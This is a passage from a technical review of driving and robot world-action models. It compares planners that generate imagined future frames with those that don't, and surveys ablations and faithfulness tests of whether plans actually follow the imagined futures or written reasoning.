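As with FSDrive, this could explain why PWM's L2 error barely changed, but it is a weaker explanation for PWM's PDMS result. A collision with another road user brings a scene's score to zero, so preventing one in 1% of scenes would raise the average by almost a point. PWM's gain of 0.8 points could come entirely from preventing collisions in about 100 scenes. PDMS can therefore reflect rare successes, as long as they don't depend on other drivers reacting.

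The direct evidence from interactive scenes favours the supporters but is limited. It includes ImagiDrive's simulated encounters and a breakdown of the Bench2Drive results by skill. UniDrive-WM improves on ORION in all five skills, and its largest gain, from 30% to 40%, is in giving way, where anticipating another driver should help most. The scores for that skill move in steps of ten percentage points, so the gain probably comes from a single route.

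## Must the frame be generated while driving?

In FSDrive's ablation, most of the reduction in L2 error came from learning to predict frames, and the planner kept that reduction without generating any. Several research groups train a model to predict future video and then switch the prediction off in the car, because generating images is slow and they think the network has already learned what it needs. Other researchers reply that when a model stops predicting, it loses abilities that ordinary test scores don't measure.

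Testing these claims requires three versions of the same model. The first is not trained to predict video. The second is trained to predict video but chooses its actions without generating any. The third is also trained to predict video, and it uses the frames it generates to choose its actions. Comparing the first and second versions shows how much the video training helps, and comparing the second and third shows how much generating frames while driving adds.

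### Prediction as a training target

DriveVLA-W0 is the best-known driving model of the direct kind. To make up for the supervision deficit described earlier, Li and colleagues add an image term to the training objective, and the model skips image generation while driving:

total loss = action loss + α × image loss

The constant α sets the weight given to the images. The token version predicts each camera image token by token from the earlier images and actions. The diffusion version removes noise from the next camera image, using its features for the present image and the action. Li and colleagues chose the next image as the target because the features already describe the present one, and reproducing the present image would teach the model little about how scenes change.

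The largest test used a private collection of 70 million images from more than a million clips. Li and colleagues trained each version with and without the image loss on three amounts of data, then tested the trained models on 100 difficult scenarios. The table shows how much the image loss changed each result. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Training images | L2 error, token version | Collisions, token version | L2 error, diffusion version | Collisions, diffusion version |
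|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70,000 | −4% | −3% | −20% | −12% |
| 700,000 | +4% | −8% | −5% | +11% |
| 70 million | −29% | −20% | −4% | −16% |

Li and colleagues conclude that predicting images helps a model benefit more from extra data. The token version's results support this. A hundred times more data lowered its L2 error from 1.60 to 1.06 metres with the image loss, but only from 1.54 to 1.48 without it. The diffusion version's results fit this conclusion poorly, because its advantage in L2 error shrinks as the data grow. All four measures do improve at 70 million images, which is better evidence than most studies in this field offer, but the test was small, at 100 scenarios.

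A smaller experiment suggests why the image loss helps. Li and colleagues pretrained models on nuPlan, a large set of ordinary drives, before fine-tuning them on NAVSIM, where difficult manoeuvres are more common. The token model got worse if it learned only actions from nuPlan, apparently because it learned driving patterns that didn't suit the new scenes. Streets look much the same in both data sets, so what a model learns from predicting images on nuPlan carries over to NAVSIM. Pretraining on images alone raised PDMS from 80.7 to 84.1, and including the car's actions in the sequence raised it to 85.6.

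*Vega* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gain. Its model follows written instructions, such as overtaking the car ahead to catch a green light. It chooses its actions first and can then generate an image of the result. Trained on actions alone, it scored 51.8 PDMS. With the next frame as an extra target it scored 77.9, and with a frame picked at random from the next eight it scored 77.3. But the actions-only version did worse than the small network without a camera described earlier, which scores 65.6 on the same benchmark. A model that sees the road and still scores lower has failed to learn the task, so the 26-point gain mostly measures how much image prediction helps when training otherwise fails.

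Both studies support training on future images, but neither includes a version of its planner that generates them while driving, so they can't rule out a benefit from doing so.

### Which tokens may read which

The experiments that do make this comparison use an attention mask. All of these models are transformers, networks that process tokens in a series of layers. Each layer updates every token with information from other tokens, an operation called attention. The mask determines which tokens can be used to update each one.

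Suppose a sequence contains tokens for the present camera images, the future video and the trajectory. During training, the future video comes from the recording, with noise added for the model to remove. If the attention mask lets the trajectory tokens attend to the video tokens, the planner learns to use them and will need some future video while driving. If the mask blocks this, the planner learns to plan without the video tokens, and an engineer can remove them after training.

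The mask must also block indirect routes. If the present-image tokens could attend to the future video, the trajectory tokens could get the same information from them one layer later. The present-image tokens may therefore attend only to one another and to other present inputs, such as the car's speed.

The future video still influences the planner through training. The same weights process the current images for both tasks, so a weight update that improves video prediction also changes the image features available to the trajectory tokens.

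Two driving models use such masks, with one difference. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SV-WAM*, let the video tokens read the trajectory, though not the reverse:

p(trajectory, video | present) = p(trajectory | present) × p(video | present, trajectory)

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SimWAM*, forbid reading in both directions, so each prediction depends only on the present:

p(trajectory, video | present) = p(trajectory | present) × p(video | present)

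In both formulas, the term for the trajectory contains no video.

### Hiding the future from the planner

SV-WAM uses images from six cameras and starts from Wan2.2, a general video model with five billion parameters. Training it to predict future video raised its EPDMS from 83.1 to 87.7. A penalty for approaching the edge of the road and a final round of fine-tuning brought the score to 91.0.

Wang and colleagues then trained the same model without the mask, so that the trajectory tokens could attend to the future video as the model generated both. The trajectory and video start as noise, and the model refines them together over a chosen number of steps.

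| Version of SV-WAM | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory can read the future video | 87.3 | 87.9 | 88.2 |
| Trajectory cannot read the future video | 91.0 | 90.9 | 90.8 |

The imagining version leaves the drivable area in about 3% of scenes and the direct version in about 1%. Wang and colleagues suspect that noise in the unfinished video spreads to the trajectory. This fits the scores in the upper row, which rise as the video gets cleaner, but a gap of 2.6 points remains after ten steps. Some of that gap may come from training, since the imagining version, like FSDrive, learns from recorded future video but has only its own predictions when driving.

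SimWAM, which uses only the front camera, shows no such gap. Its direct version scores 90.3 PDMS, compared with 90.1 when the trajectory can read the future video and 90.2 when each can read the other. Differences this small could easily come from chance, so hiding the future had no clear effect on SimWAM's driving quality, but it cut planning time from about 1,500 milliseconds to 518. SV-WAM's improvement from the mask may therefore be due to its particular design rather than a general harm from imagining the future.

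Training on video helps both models. SimWAM scored 86.5 when Zhao and colleagues left its pretrained video network unchanged, 88.4 when they trained the network to predict trajectories, and 90.3 when they also trained it to predict future video.

They also tested whether the network's features for the present image contain information about the future. Using only those features, one small probe network predicted how nearby vehicles would move, and another predicted the car's own path. Both were clearly more accurate with features from the video-trained model. This fairly directly supports the idea that training leaves a forecast in the network's features for the present. But a probe can find information that the planner ignores, so the test doesn't show that the forecast caused the better driving.

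The driving designs ReDrive and RAF-VLA also drop generation altogether. The evidence in driving is mixed, however, because ForeDrive gained more from supplying predictions to its planner than from training on them.

### The same case for robots

The mask in these driving models follows earlier work on robot arms. *Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) built all three of its versions on Wan2.2. Of the two imagining versions, one generates video and actions together, and the other finishes the video before it infers the actions. RoboTwin is a simulated benchmark of more than 50 tasks for a two-armed robot, and LIBERO has 40 simulated tasks.

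| Version | RoboTwin success (%) | LIBERO success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No video training | 83.8 | 93.5 |
| Direct (Fast-WAM) | 91.8 | 97.6 |
| Imagining, video and actions together | 90.6 | 98.5 |
| Imagining, video first | 91.3 | 98.0 |

Training on video raises scores by 8 points on RoboTwin and 4 on LIBERO, while generating video before acting raises or lowers them by about a point. On a real robot that folds towels, the version without video training succeeded 10% of the time. The version that was trained on video but doesn't generate it did far better and took 190 milliseconds to choose its actions, compared with 810 for the version that generates the video first.

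Fast-WAM and the version that generates video and actions together have similar average results, but they can differ widely on individual tasks. Fast-WAM opened a microwave in 62 of 100 ordinary trials, while the joint version did so in 3. The joint version did better at moving a can to a pot, succeeding 97 times to Fast-WAM's 90. Yuan and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the overall results that video prediction may be valuable mainly in training.

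### Robots in unfamiliar conditions

The comparisons of direct and imagining versions so far all tested each model on the kind of situation it was trained on. *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2026) repeated Fast-WAM's comparison and then changed the conditions. Its two models have the same architecture, data and training budget, and differ only in whether the action tokens can attend to the future video tokens.

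| Test in simulation | Imagining version, success (%) | Direct version, success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 97.75 | 96.85 |
| Familiar tasks, altered scenes | 67.7 | 53.8 |
| Trained on 10 demonstrations per task | 97.0 | 88.5 |
| New tasks, nothing seen beforehand | 6.3 | 2.1 |
| New tasks, seen on video without actions | 69.9 | 5.9 |

The altered scenes included changes to camera position, lighting, background and instruction wording, and the model was not retrained for them. The test with fewer demonstrations used less than the usual 40 to 50 per task.

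For the last two rows, Zhou and colleagues divided the tasks into four groups, trained on three and tested on the fourth. In one variant, the models also had videos of the new tasks, without the motor commands. These videos could train only the part of the model that predicts video. They raised the imagining version's success by 64 points and the direct version's by 4.

A plausible explanation is that the two versions learn to act differently. The imagining version learns inverse dynamics, which it can apply to a new task as soon as it can predict how the task should go. The direct version learns which movement suits the current scene, and better forecasts help it little because its action tokens have no access to them.

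*iWAM* (Kapoor, Mark and colleagues, 2026) found a similar loss with DROID, a large and varied collection of real robot recordings. The paper compared a direct, Fast-WAM-style model with one that generates the future first, on tasks absent from training. In simulation, the direct model succeeded in 9.2% of trials and the other model in 96.7%. On a real robot, the direct model succeeded in 8 of 60 trials (13.3%) and the other in 48 of 60 (80.0%). When the task was to put three blocks in a bowl, the direct model placed at least one block in 80% of attempts but never all three.

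The size of the loss depends on the test and the training. In Kapoor and colleagues' tests on altered versions of the LIBERO tasks, the imagining model scored 51.6% and the direct one 44.5%. Training the video and action networks in separate stages raised the scores to 54.4% and 51.3%, narrowing the gap from 7.1 points to 3.1.

Training on more data may also provide some of the benefit of imagining future frames. In Zhou and colleagues' test with altered scenes, π0.5 had the highest average, 84.4%. It is a vision-language-action model that generates no video but has learned from a large amount of robot data. It had no comparable advantage on the new tasks, where it succeeded 9.4% of the time and could not learn from videos without actions. Zhou and colleagues did not pretrain their own models on large-scale robot data, and they leave open whether their findings would hold if they did.

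### One pass over pure noise

Zhou and colleagues then tested how much of the future the model has to generate. Their imagining version normally refines the video over ten passes through the video network, while the actions develop alongside it. In the trained model, they stopped the video after fewer passes and changed nothing else.

Most of the gain came from the first pass, when the tokens for the future video contained only random noise. On one group of LIBERO tasks, a single pass beat the direct version by 8 to 90 points on the four tests of generalization. The other nine passes added at most 1.8 points on any test, and they lowered the score under altered conditions.

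The training objective suggests how noise can be useful. Let y be the real future video, as a latent, and ε the noise. The model receives a mixture of the two and learns to predict their difference:

mixture = (1 − τ) y + τ ε

target = ε − y

On the first pass τ is 1, so the mixture is pure noise and contains no trace of y. The network can only estimate y from the present scene. Under a squared-error penalty, its best answer is

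ε − E[y | present]

where E[y | present] is the average of all the futures that could follow. To answer well, the network has to work out an average future in a single pass, and the action tokens can read the features it computes along the way.

If decoded, that average would look blurred because it mixes the possible outcomes. The later passes settle on one outcome and sharpen it, which improves the picture but may do little to help the planner choose an action. Zhou and colleagues say the benefit comes from preparing the future rather than generating it.

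The Simple-WAM model builds on this result. It always makes one pass over noise, and half of its training uses pure noise to prepare it for this. In altered scenes it succeeds 79.5% of the time, compared with 67.7% for the version that generates the full video. On new tasks seen only on video, it succeeds 73.6% of the time. Its planning time is close to the direct version's.

Replacing the noise with zeros cut success on one group of new tasks from 97.2% to 9.8%, and replacing it with vectors learned in training cut success to 10.6%. The video model learned in pretraining to turn noise into video, so noise in those positions triggers that computation, but unfamiliar inputs apparently don't.

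Kapoor and colleagues also use a single pass, but they argue that training on random noise works poorly when the data are varied. Suppose a robot can go around an obstacle on either side, and in the recorded example it went left. Features computed from random noise are unrelated to that choice, so the action network has to learn "left" from features that suit "right" equally well.

During training, their model, iWAM, runs the video model backwards to find the noise that would have produced the recorded future. The action network then learns from features computed at that noise. A standard video model predicts only the direction of the next small step, so they also train theirs to predict the average direction of the whole route from noise to video. In use, iWAM picks its noise at random, and that noise determines which future the robot acts on. In simulation, it comes close to the success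 rate of full generation in about a sixth of the planning time. Zhou and colleagues got good results from random noise on LIBERO and RoboTwin, so the disagreement may be due to how varied the recordings are.

### A single frame three seconds ahead

*GlanceWAM* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot model that generates only one future frame at a time, as a latent. The frame shows the scene about three seconds later, and the robot uses it for roughly four short groups of movements before the model replaces it. On 24 simulated kitchen tasks, a version with the same video training but no generated frame succeeded 64.4% of the time. Success rose to 71.5% with the frame, and to 72.2% after a change to how the action network reads it. Two repeat runs gave 71.4% and 71.2%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gain.

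Setting the frame's tokens to zero in the finished model lowered success to 61.6%, below that of the version that never had a frame, so the model had evidently come to depend on the frame. As with Simple-WAM, sharpness made almost no difference. Success was 71.2% with one refinement step and 71.5% with ten, although the pictures visibly differed.

The result did depend on how far ahead the frames were: 66.3% at 1.4 seconds, 71.6% at 3 seconds and 71.1% at 3.8 seconds. Wang and colleagues argue that the scene barely changes over a very short interval, so predicting it amounts to copying the present. FSDrive and VLA-World predict frames only half a second ahead, which may limit what those frames can add. But the best interval for kitchen tasks may not be the best for driving, where much of what is in view three seconds later may be outside the current frame.

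### What a driving test would need

The large losses from skipping imagination all come from studies of robot arms. The mask comparisons for SV-WAM and SimWAM found little difference, but they used ordinary NAVSIM scenes. These scenes correspond to the familiar tasks in the robot studies, where the versions with and without imagination also performed nearly equally.

Some results suggest that direct driving models don't fail as badly on unfamiliar data as direct robot models do. Zhao and colleagues tested SimWAM on nuScenes without training it there, and it had an average L2 error of 0.96 metres and a collision rate of 0.05%. DriveWAM, which generates video latents before it plans, had the same error and a collision rate of 0.06%. On NAVSIM's harder two-stage test, SV-WAM scores 36.1 and DriveLaW, which plans from a video generator's latents, scores 30.6. These systems also differ in their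 cameras, training and components, so the comparisons can't isolate the effect of video generation.

Most driving consists of following a lane, and driving companies own far more recordings than robotics laboratories, both of which favour the direct approach. But cars and pedestrians move by themselves, whereas objects on a kitchen counter stay put until the robot moves them, so forecasts should matter more on the road.

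A fair test would train direct and imagining planners that differ only in their mask, along with a planner that makes one pass over noise. Researchers could then move the cameras, change the weather, or cut the number of recorded drives to a fifth. They could also adapt the hardest robot test by removing all roundabouts from the recordings with trajectories and supplying only dashcam video of them. If the robot result carries over, the imagining planner should learn to drive roundabouts from the video and the direct planner should not. The planners would have to drive in closed loop, so that one that has never driven a roundabout can make mistakes and recover.

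### No frame to inspect

The choice also affects what a person can check. A direct planner generates no future frames while driving, so there is no record of what it predicted before a near miss. DriveVLA-W0, SV-WAM and SimWAM can all render future images on request, but they don't use these images to choose the path. Wang and colleagues confirmed this for SV-WAM by running it with and without the future video tokens. The trajectories were identical up to rounding error, as the mask guarantees.

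The mask determines what an engineer can learn from such an image. SV-WAM's video tokens attend to the trajectory, so its video shows what the model predicts will follow from the chosen path. SimWAM's video tokens can't attend to the trajectory, so its video isn't even a preview of the plan. Zhao and colleagues show an example in which a pedestrian enters a crosswalk in the predicted frames and the car's planned path has it slow down to let them cross. SimWAM would plan exactly the same path if someone erased the pedestrian from those frames, so the frames aren't the reason for braking.

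The predicted frames and the planned path come from the same features of the present image. If a pedestrian is missing from the frames, the features may not encode that pedestrian either, which gives an engineer a reason to look further. But the planner may still have detected the pedestrian, or it may fail to detect one that the frames show clearly.

Simple-WAM's planning includes a step that concerns the future, but that step doesn't produce a finished picture. An engineer could run the remaining passes to get a sharp picture, but it would show details the model had not computed when it chose its actions. GlanceWAM is easier to inspect. It never decodes its predicted frame into pixels while controlling the robot, but an engineer can save the latent that the action network used and decode it later.

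## Does the planner follow what it imagined?

A visible intermediate step is faithful if it causes the final action. Suppose a planner generates a frame with a pedestrian in the road and then brakes. The frame may have caused the braking, or both may have come from what the network recognised in the camera image, as in SimWAM. In the second case, the car would have braked without the frame.

A better score with imagined frames than without them doesn't show that the planner followed the frames. FSDrive's collision rate fell when it drew a frame before planning, but drawing also gave the network 384 more tokens of computation. The robot model Simple-WAM got its benefit from a single pass over noise, before any picture had formed. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut et al., 2025) describes the same problem in vision-language models that write out their reasoning. The network's internal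 features can lead straight to the answer, with the written chain serving only to justify it afterwards.

Uppaal and colleagues use "visual faithfulness" differently, to mean that the chain's statements about an image are true. Whether an imagined frame is accurate is separate from whether the planner follows it, since a planner can ignore an accurate frame or follow a wrong one.

### Changing the future and nothing else

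To test for faithfulness, a researcher changes the imagined future, keeps every other input the same, and compares the two trajectories. With I for the camera images, Q for the original frame and Q′ for the altered one, the effect is

effect = W(I, Q′) − W(I, Q)

If the effect is zero for every Q′, the frame does not influence the plan. SV-WAM is designed so that its plans do not depend on its video. If the effect is not zero, the plan depends on the frame, but the planner may not follow what the frame shows. When Q′ shows the car ahead braking, a faithful planner should slow down. A planner that veers off whenever its frame looks unusual depends on the frame but is not faithful to it.

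### Seven futures for the same scene

ForeDrive, which predicts latents rather than pictures, has the most thorough test of this kind in driving. It uses one front-camera image and the car's speed and acceleration to predict the image features 1, 2, 3 and 4 seconds later. The planner starts from the features of the present image and adds information from the four predictions, each scaled by a learned weight.

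Wang and colleagues changed only the predicted latents in a trained model, on all 12,147 NAVSIM test scenes. They used a version without two of ForeDrive's other components, so that information about the predicted future could reach the planner only through these latents. With the latents unchanged, this version scores 89.4 PDMS, and the full model scores 89.9.

| Future given to the planner | No at-fault collision | Stays on the road | Time to collision | Progress | PDMS |
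|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latents of the true future | 98.9 | 97.0 | 96.0 | 83.5 | 89.6 |
| The model's own predictions (normal) | 98.7 | 97.1 | 95.4 | 83.6 | 89.4 |
| Predictions in shuffled time order | 98.7 | 97.1 | 95.4 | 83.6 | 89.4 |
| Predictions with 75% of tokens dropped | 98.9 | 96.7 | 95.7 | 82.7 | 89.0 |
| No future (all zeros) | 98.9 | 95.8 | 95.9 | 81.2 | 88.0 |
| The present, repeated four times | 98.3 | 95.6 | 93.7 | 81.7 | 87.0 |
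| Predictions from another scene | 98.0 | 95.9 | 93.2 | 81.7 | 87.0 |

The planner uses the content of the predictions. Its score fell by 2.4 points when it was given predictions from another scene. Those predictions are as well formed as the right ones, so a planner that only needed some ordinary input in those positions would have kept its score.

A wrong future also does more harm than no future. Without a future, the car makes less progress and leaves the road more often, but its time-to-collision score rises slightly. With another scene's future, it fails the time-to-collision test in about 270 more scenes than normal and causes more collisions. Wang and colleagues suggest that the planner can give little weight to a nearly empty input but relies on one that looks like a normal prediction. Relying on forecasts therefore gives a planner an additional way to fail.

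The forecasts help less than the drop to 88.0 without a future suggests. A version trained and tested without futures scores 88.9, so the forecasts themselves account for 0.5 of the 1.4 points lost. The other 0.9 comes from removing an input that the planner was trained to use. The robot model GlanceWAM behaved the same way when its frame was set to zero.

### How far the planner follows

These results also suggest that ForeDrive doesn't derive its path from the imagined future, as a planner based on inverse dynamics would. The repeated present looks like the view from a camera that hasn't moved for four seconds. Given that input, an inverse dynamics planner would output a path for a stationary car, and its progress would collapse. ForeDrive's progress fell only from 83.6 to 81.7.

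Results with the true future support the same conclusion. The planner gained only 0.2 points when it received latents from images that the camera recorded along the human driver's path. Human drivers score 94.8, so the planner should come close to that score if it could infer the path from the latents. Wang and colleagues attribute the small gain to a mismatch between these latents and the predictions the planner learned from, which are smoother than real features. Whatever the cause, ForeDrive seems to plan mainly from the present image and to use the future for adjustments. A version whose planner receives only the predicted futures scores 84.2.

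Shuffling the time order of ForeDrive's four predictions changed none of the subscores, so the planner apparently ignores their order. Order matters for planning because a pedestrian who is in the lane after one second and gone after four requires a different plan from one who steps into the lane after four. However, the researchers acknowledge that if the smoothed predictions closely resemble one another, swapping them would change little even if the planner did use their order.

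*What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the opposite pattern in a robotics experiment that altered the future latents of two robot models while the models were generating their actions. Mixing in noise at up to half strength changed the actions by less than 1% and had no substantial effect on success. Reversing the order of the two future latents lowered success by 6 to 11% on familiar tasks and by 24 to 32% in altered scenes.

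The disagreement about content may be smaller than it looks. Half-strength noise leaves part of the correct future intact, and diffusion models should tolerate it because they are trained on noisy latents. The robot experiment also never substituted a future from another scene, the change that hurt ForeDrive most. The disagreement about order is harder to explain. The robot models generate the future gradually alongside the actions, so reversing its order partway through also disrupts that process. ForeDrive, by contrast, finishes all four predictions before planning begins.

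### Accurate forecasts and useful ones

Wang and colleagues compared four ways of training ForeDrive and found that better forecasts came with worse plans. The opposite should happen if a planner uses the content of its forecasts. In the table, the encoder is the network that turns the camera image into features. Similarity measures how closely the predicted future features match the true ones, with 1 being a perfect match.

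| Training method | Similarity to the true future | PDMS |
|---|---|---|
| World model first, then frozen while the planner learns | 0.843 | 87.9 |
| Both together, but planning errors don't change the encoder | 0.838 | 88.6 |
| Both together, but the planner receives no futures | 0.769 | 89.6 |
| Both together, and the planner receives futures (ForeDrive) | 0.759 | 89.9 |

The two methods with the most accurate forecasts, in the first two rows, have the lowest planning scores. This doesn't show that poor forecasts help, because the encoder in these methods can't learn from planning errors, so the planner also has less suitable features of the present image. The third row confirms that these features matter, because its planner receives no forecasts and still scores at least a point higher than the first two.

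The similarity scores also have different targets, because each compares a prediction with the features that the model's own encoder computes for the real future image. Once planning has changed the encoder, those features contain different information and may be harder to predict. A prediction that captures every leaf on a tree could score well in one set of features and still be useless for steering. The safer conclusion is that how accurately a model predicts general image features is a poor guide to whether its predictions help the planner.

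Wang and colleagues also tested how much information the latents contain about the right path. They froze the encoder and world model, then trained a small network to predict the human driver's trajectory from one kind of latent at a time. They repeated the test with the time order shuffled.

| Latents given to the small network | Average error (m) | Average error, order shuffled (m) |
|---|---|---|
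| ForeDrive's predictions | 1.55 | 2.52 |
| Predictions from a model trained for accurate forecasts | 1.83 | 3.38 |
| True future | 2.10 | 2.93 |
| Present | 2.31 | n/a |

ForeDrive's predictions reveal the path better than the more accurate forecasts do, which supports the view that training for planning makes the latents more useful. Oddly, its predictions also reveal the path better than the latents of the true future do. This may be because ForeDrive's predictor also receives the ego status, while the latents of the true future come from images alone.

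The last column shows that shuffling ForeDrive's four predictions raises the small network's error by almost a metre, so the predictions differ in ways that depend on time, and the network learned to use those differences. The planner's score doesn't change when the predictions are shuffled, so the planner evidently makes little use of those differences.

A person can't look at these latents directly. Wang and colleagues trained a separate decoder that turns them into coarse pictures of the road layout and nearby vehicles, but the planner never uses those pictures. The interventions show that the plan depends on the latents, but a decoded picture may leave out the information that affected the plan.

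### Taking the future out of DriveWLA

*DriveWLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that joins three networks, one each for video, language and action. The video network takes four recent camera frames and two future latents, one for the next two seconds and one for the two seconds after that. The future latents start as noise, and the network makes one pass over them, as in Simple-WAM. It never turns them into frames.

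| Version of DriveWLA | Stays on the road | Time to collision | Progress | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 97.7 | 97.2 | 84.0 | 90.8 |
| Future features set to zero | 97.3 | 97.8 | 81.2 | 89.7 |
| Future latents removed | 93.6 | 93.2 | 77.7 | 84.1 |
| Trained without future latents | 97.0 | 96.5 | 83.3 | 89.8 |

All four scores come from versions trained only by imitation. Much of the 6.7-point drop after removal probably comes from damage to the rest of the network rather than from the loss of the forecast. In a transformer, each token divides its attention among the tokens it can read, and the shares add up to 1. Suppose a trajectory token gives 30% of its attention to the future latents and 70% to everything else. If the future latents are deleted, the remaining shares have to add up to 1, so each grows by a factor of 1 / 0.7, or about 1.43. The same distortion occurs in all 28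 layers, and the model was not trained with it.

Setting the features to zero disrupts the model less, because the tokens stay in place and still receive a share of the attention. It lowers the score by 1.1 points. The version trained without future latents could adapt to their absence, and it scores 1.0 point below the normal model. One point is therefore a better estimate of what the future latents contribute, although it comes from a single training run of each version.

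Like ForeDrive, DriveWLA drives more cautiously with zeroed features. Its progress falls and its time-to-collision score rises slightly. Both planners seem to use the forecast as evidence that they can keep going. Adding frames had the opposite effect in PWM, making it safer and slower, so the effect of a forecast on caution depends on the planner.

The DriveWLA tests show that the planner uses the future latents, but not that it follows any particular prediction, because none of the tests replaces the predicted future with a different one. It is also unclear how far these latents are still predictions, because imitation training uses the recorded trajectories as its only target and never compares the latents with the real future video.

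To check whether the latents contain information about movement, the researchers trained small networks to predict where surrounding objects would go over the next four seconds. For moving objects, a network given only each object's present position had an average error of 8.7 metres. Adding the features from the future latents reduced it to 6.6 metres before imitation training and 6.0 metres afterwards. The latents therefore still contained information about motion after imitation training, but it was coarse. A predictor given each object's recent movement had an error of about 1.8 metres, which the future features lowered to 1.6.

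### A correct frame and a wrong instruction

FSDrive generates frames that a person can look at, and Zeng and colleagues offer one demonstration that its planner follows them. When they gave the model a wrong navigation instruction and no frame, its planned path deviated widely from the human driver's and risked a collision. They then had the model generate a frame with the correct instruction before planning with the wrong one, and the path was close to the human driver's.

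In this demonstration, both plans use the same camera images and the same wrong instruction, but only one is given a frame. The path improves with the frame, which suggests that the frame influences the plan. This is consistent with inverse dynamics, where the planner infers the direction of travel from the frame and prioritizes it over the instruction.

However, the evidence is a few pictures, with no count of how often the correction worked. Even if the plan followed the frame in only one scene out of five, a researcher who tried 20 scenes would expect to find four good examples. A frame drawn under the wrong instruction would have been a useful control, to test whether any frame would steady the plan. The reverse experiment would also have been useful, with the planner given the correct instruction but a frame drawn under a wrong one. If the planner follows its frames, its plan should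 then go wrong.

Zeng and colleagues describe the result as a way of mitigating instruction errors, but they supplied the correct instruction themselves for generating the frame. On the road, the same instruction would shape both the frame and the plan. The demonstration also tests only which way the car turns, not whether a pedestrian in the frame makes it brake.

### Models that overlook their own pictures

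Research on general vision-language models gives a reason not to assume faithfulness. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied two models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, that answer questions about detailed photographs. Each model writes some reasoning, zooms in on part of the photograph, and continues with the enlarged crop as extra context.

The researchers altered the words and the pictures separately. They used a language model to insert one mistake into the reasoning, such as the wrong colour for an object, and a program to replace the crop with a different region that barely overlapped it. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on V* Bench, a test of finding small details.

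| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Mistake in the text | Wrong crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 89.0 | −13.1 | −1.0 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 87.4 | −8.2 | −1.6 |

Neither effect of the wrong crop was statistically significant. The models answered almost as well with the wrong part of the picture, so the crops shown to users are poor evidence of how the models reached their answers.

Liu and colleagues blame the training, which rewarded the models for zooming in without checking whether they had found the right place. They added a reward that a model earns only if a second model can answer the question correctly from the crops alone. Smaller crops earn a larger reward. After this training, a wrong crop lowered accuracy by a statistically significant 3.7 points, while a mistake in the text lowered it by 17.8. VLA-World's training has a weakness similar to that of the original training, because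 one of its rewards checks only whether the image has the right number of valid tokens.

The comparison with driving has limits. A crop repeats part of a photograph that the model already has, so ignoring it may not affect the answer. An imagined frame also derives from the input, but the network has to compute it. The researchers also kept the written reasoning fixed when they replaced a crop. If the model had already written that the cart was green, it could answer from that text without using the crop. A test of VLA-World would have the same problem, because the model writes an assessment of its imagined frame before planning. An edit to the frame might appear to have no effect unless the model also rewrote the assessment.

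### Written reasoning in driving models

Several studies have applied such tests to the text that driving models write. *Commit2Drive* (2026) reports a test of SimLingo, which produces a commentary and then a trajectory. On 9,620 frames from 220 simulated routes, the experimenters set the commentary to a chosen decision and had the model plan again. The new plan followed a decision to accelerate 67% of the time, to stop 29%, to keep speed 20% and to slow down 13%. The average across the four decisions was 32%, so the commentary would often mislead a reader who took it as an account of the plan.

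When the plan departs from the written reasoning, the plan may be correct. *Commit2Drive* also compares two other models with an expert driver. In one of them, ORION, the written decision about yielding matched the expert's on 49% of frames, while the planned trajectory matched it on 80%. Forcing such a planner to follow its text would make it more faithful but a worse driver, unless the text also improved.

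What a test can show depends on what it edits. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) changes only the stated action in the reasoning, replacing it with one that contradicts the path. This isolates the link between the stated action and the waypoints. One of the tests in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) instead removes from the camera image an object that the model singled out in its reasoning, then has the model produce new reasoning and a new trajectory. If both change, both depend on the object. But this test alone can't show that the reasoning changed the trajectory, because the edited image may have changed it directly.

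### Editing the frame

No driving study appears to have edited a rendered future frame and measured how the trajectory changes. FSDrive would suit this test because its frame is a separate set of tokens that the planner reads before producing any waypoints.

The simplest version needs no image editing. For a car at 10 metres per second, researchers could replace the imagined frame with the view recorded 0.3 seconds ahead, after 3 metres, with lane lines and boxes drawn in as usual. As a baseline, they would use the recorded view from half a second ahead, after 5 metres. A planner that infers its movement from the frame should then plan to cover 2 metres less in the first half second. The degree of following is

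change in planned distance / change in imagined distance

A score of 1 would mean that the planner takes its speed entirely from the frame, and 0 that it does not use the frame. A planner that shortened its path by 0.5 metres would score 0.25. The test should be run with and without ego status, since a planner that is given its own speed has less need to infer it.

Testing whether the planner responds to an imagined hazard requires editing the imagined frame. If a pedestrian were standing at the kerb 10 metres ahead, researchers would decode the frame, move the figure and its box 0.7 metres into the lane, convert the picture back into tokens, and have the model plan again. The figure would move about 11 pixels in FSDrive's frame, which is more than the width of a token. Moving a visible pedestrian is a better test than adding a new one, because a planner might reasonably ignore a figure that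 is absent from the camera image.

The test would need two controls. One is a frame that is decoded and converted back to tokens without an edit, since that process alone may alter some tokens. The other is an edit of the same size that shouldn't affect the plan, such as moving a pedestrian along the far pavement. For scenes where the right response is less obvious than braking, *CausalDriveBench* (2026) pairs questions about hypothetical changes with alternative trajectories, which could serve as a reference.

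If the car brakes for the pedestrian in the lane and not for the one on the far pavement, the planner follows what the frame shows. If the car reacts equally to both, the planner depends on the frame but not on the hazard in it. If neither edit changes the path, the frame doesn't explain how the car behaves around pedestrians, and any fall in collisions must come from training, extra computation or some other part of the frame.

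The opposite edit, erasing from the imagined frame a pedestrian who is plainly visible in the camera image, matters more for safety. A planner that fully followed the imagined frame would speed up, so a mistake in that frame could make it ignore a real person. ForeDrive had a higher collision rate when it was given another scene's future, which suggests that this risk is real. Ideally, a planner could brake for an imagined hazard without ever letting an imagined clear road override the camera image.

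## What happens to the pictures when the car must decide in real time?

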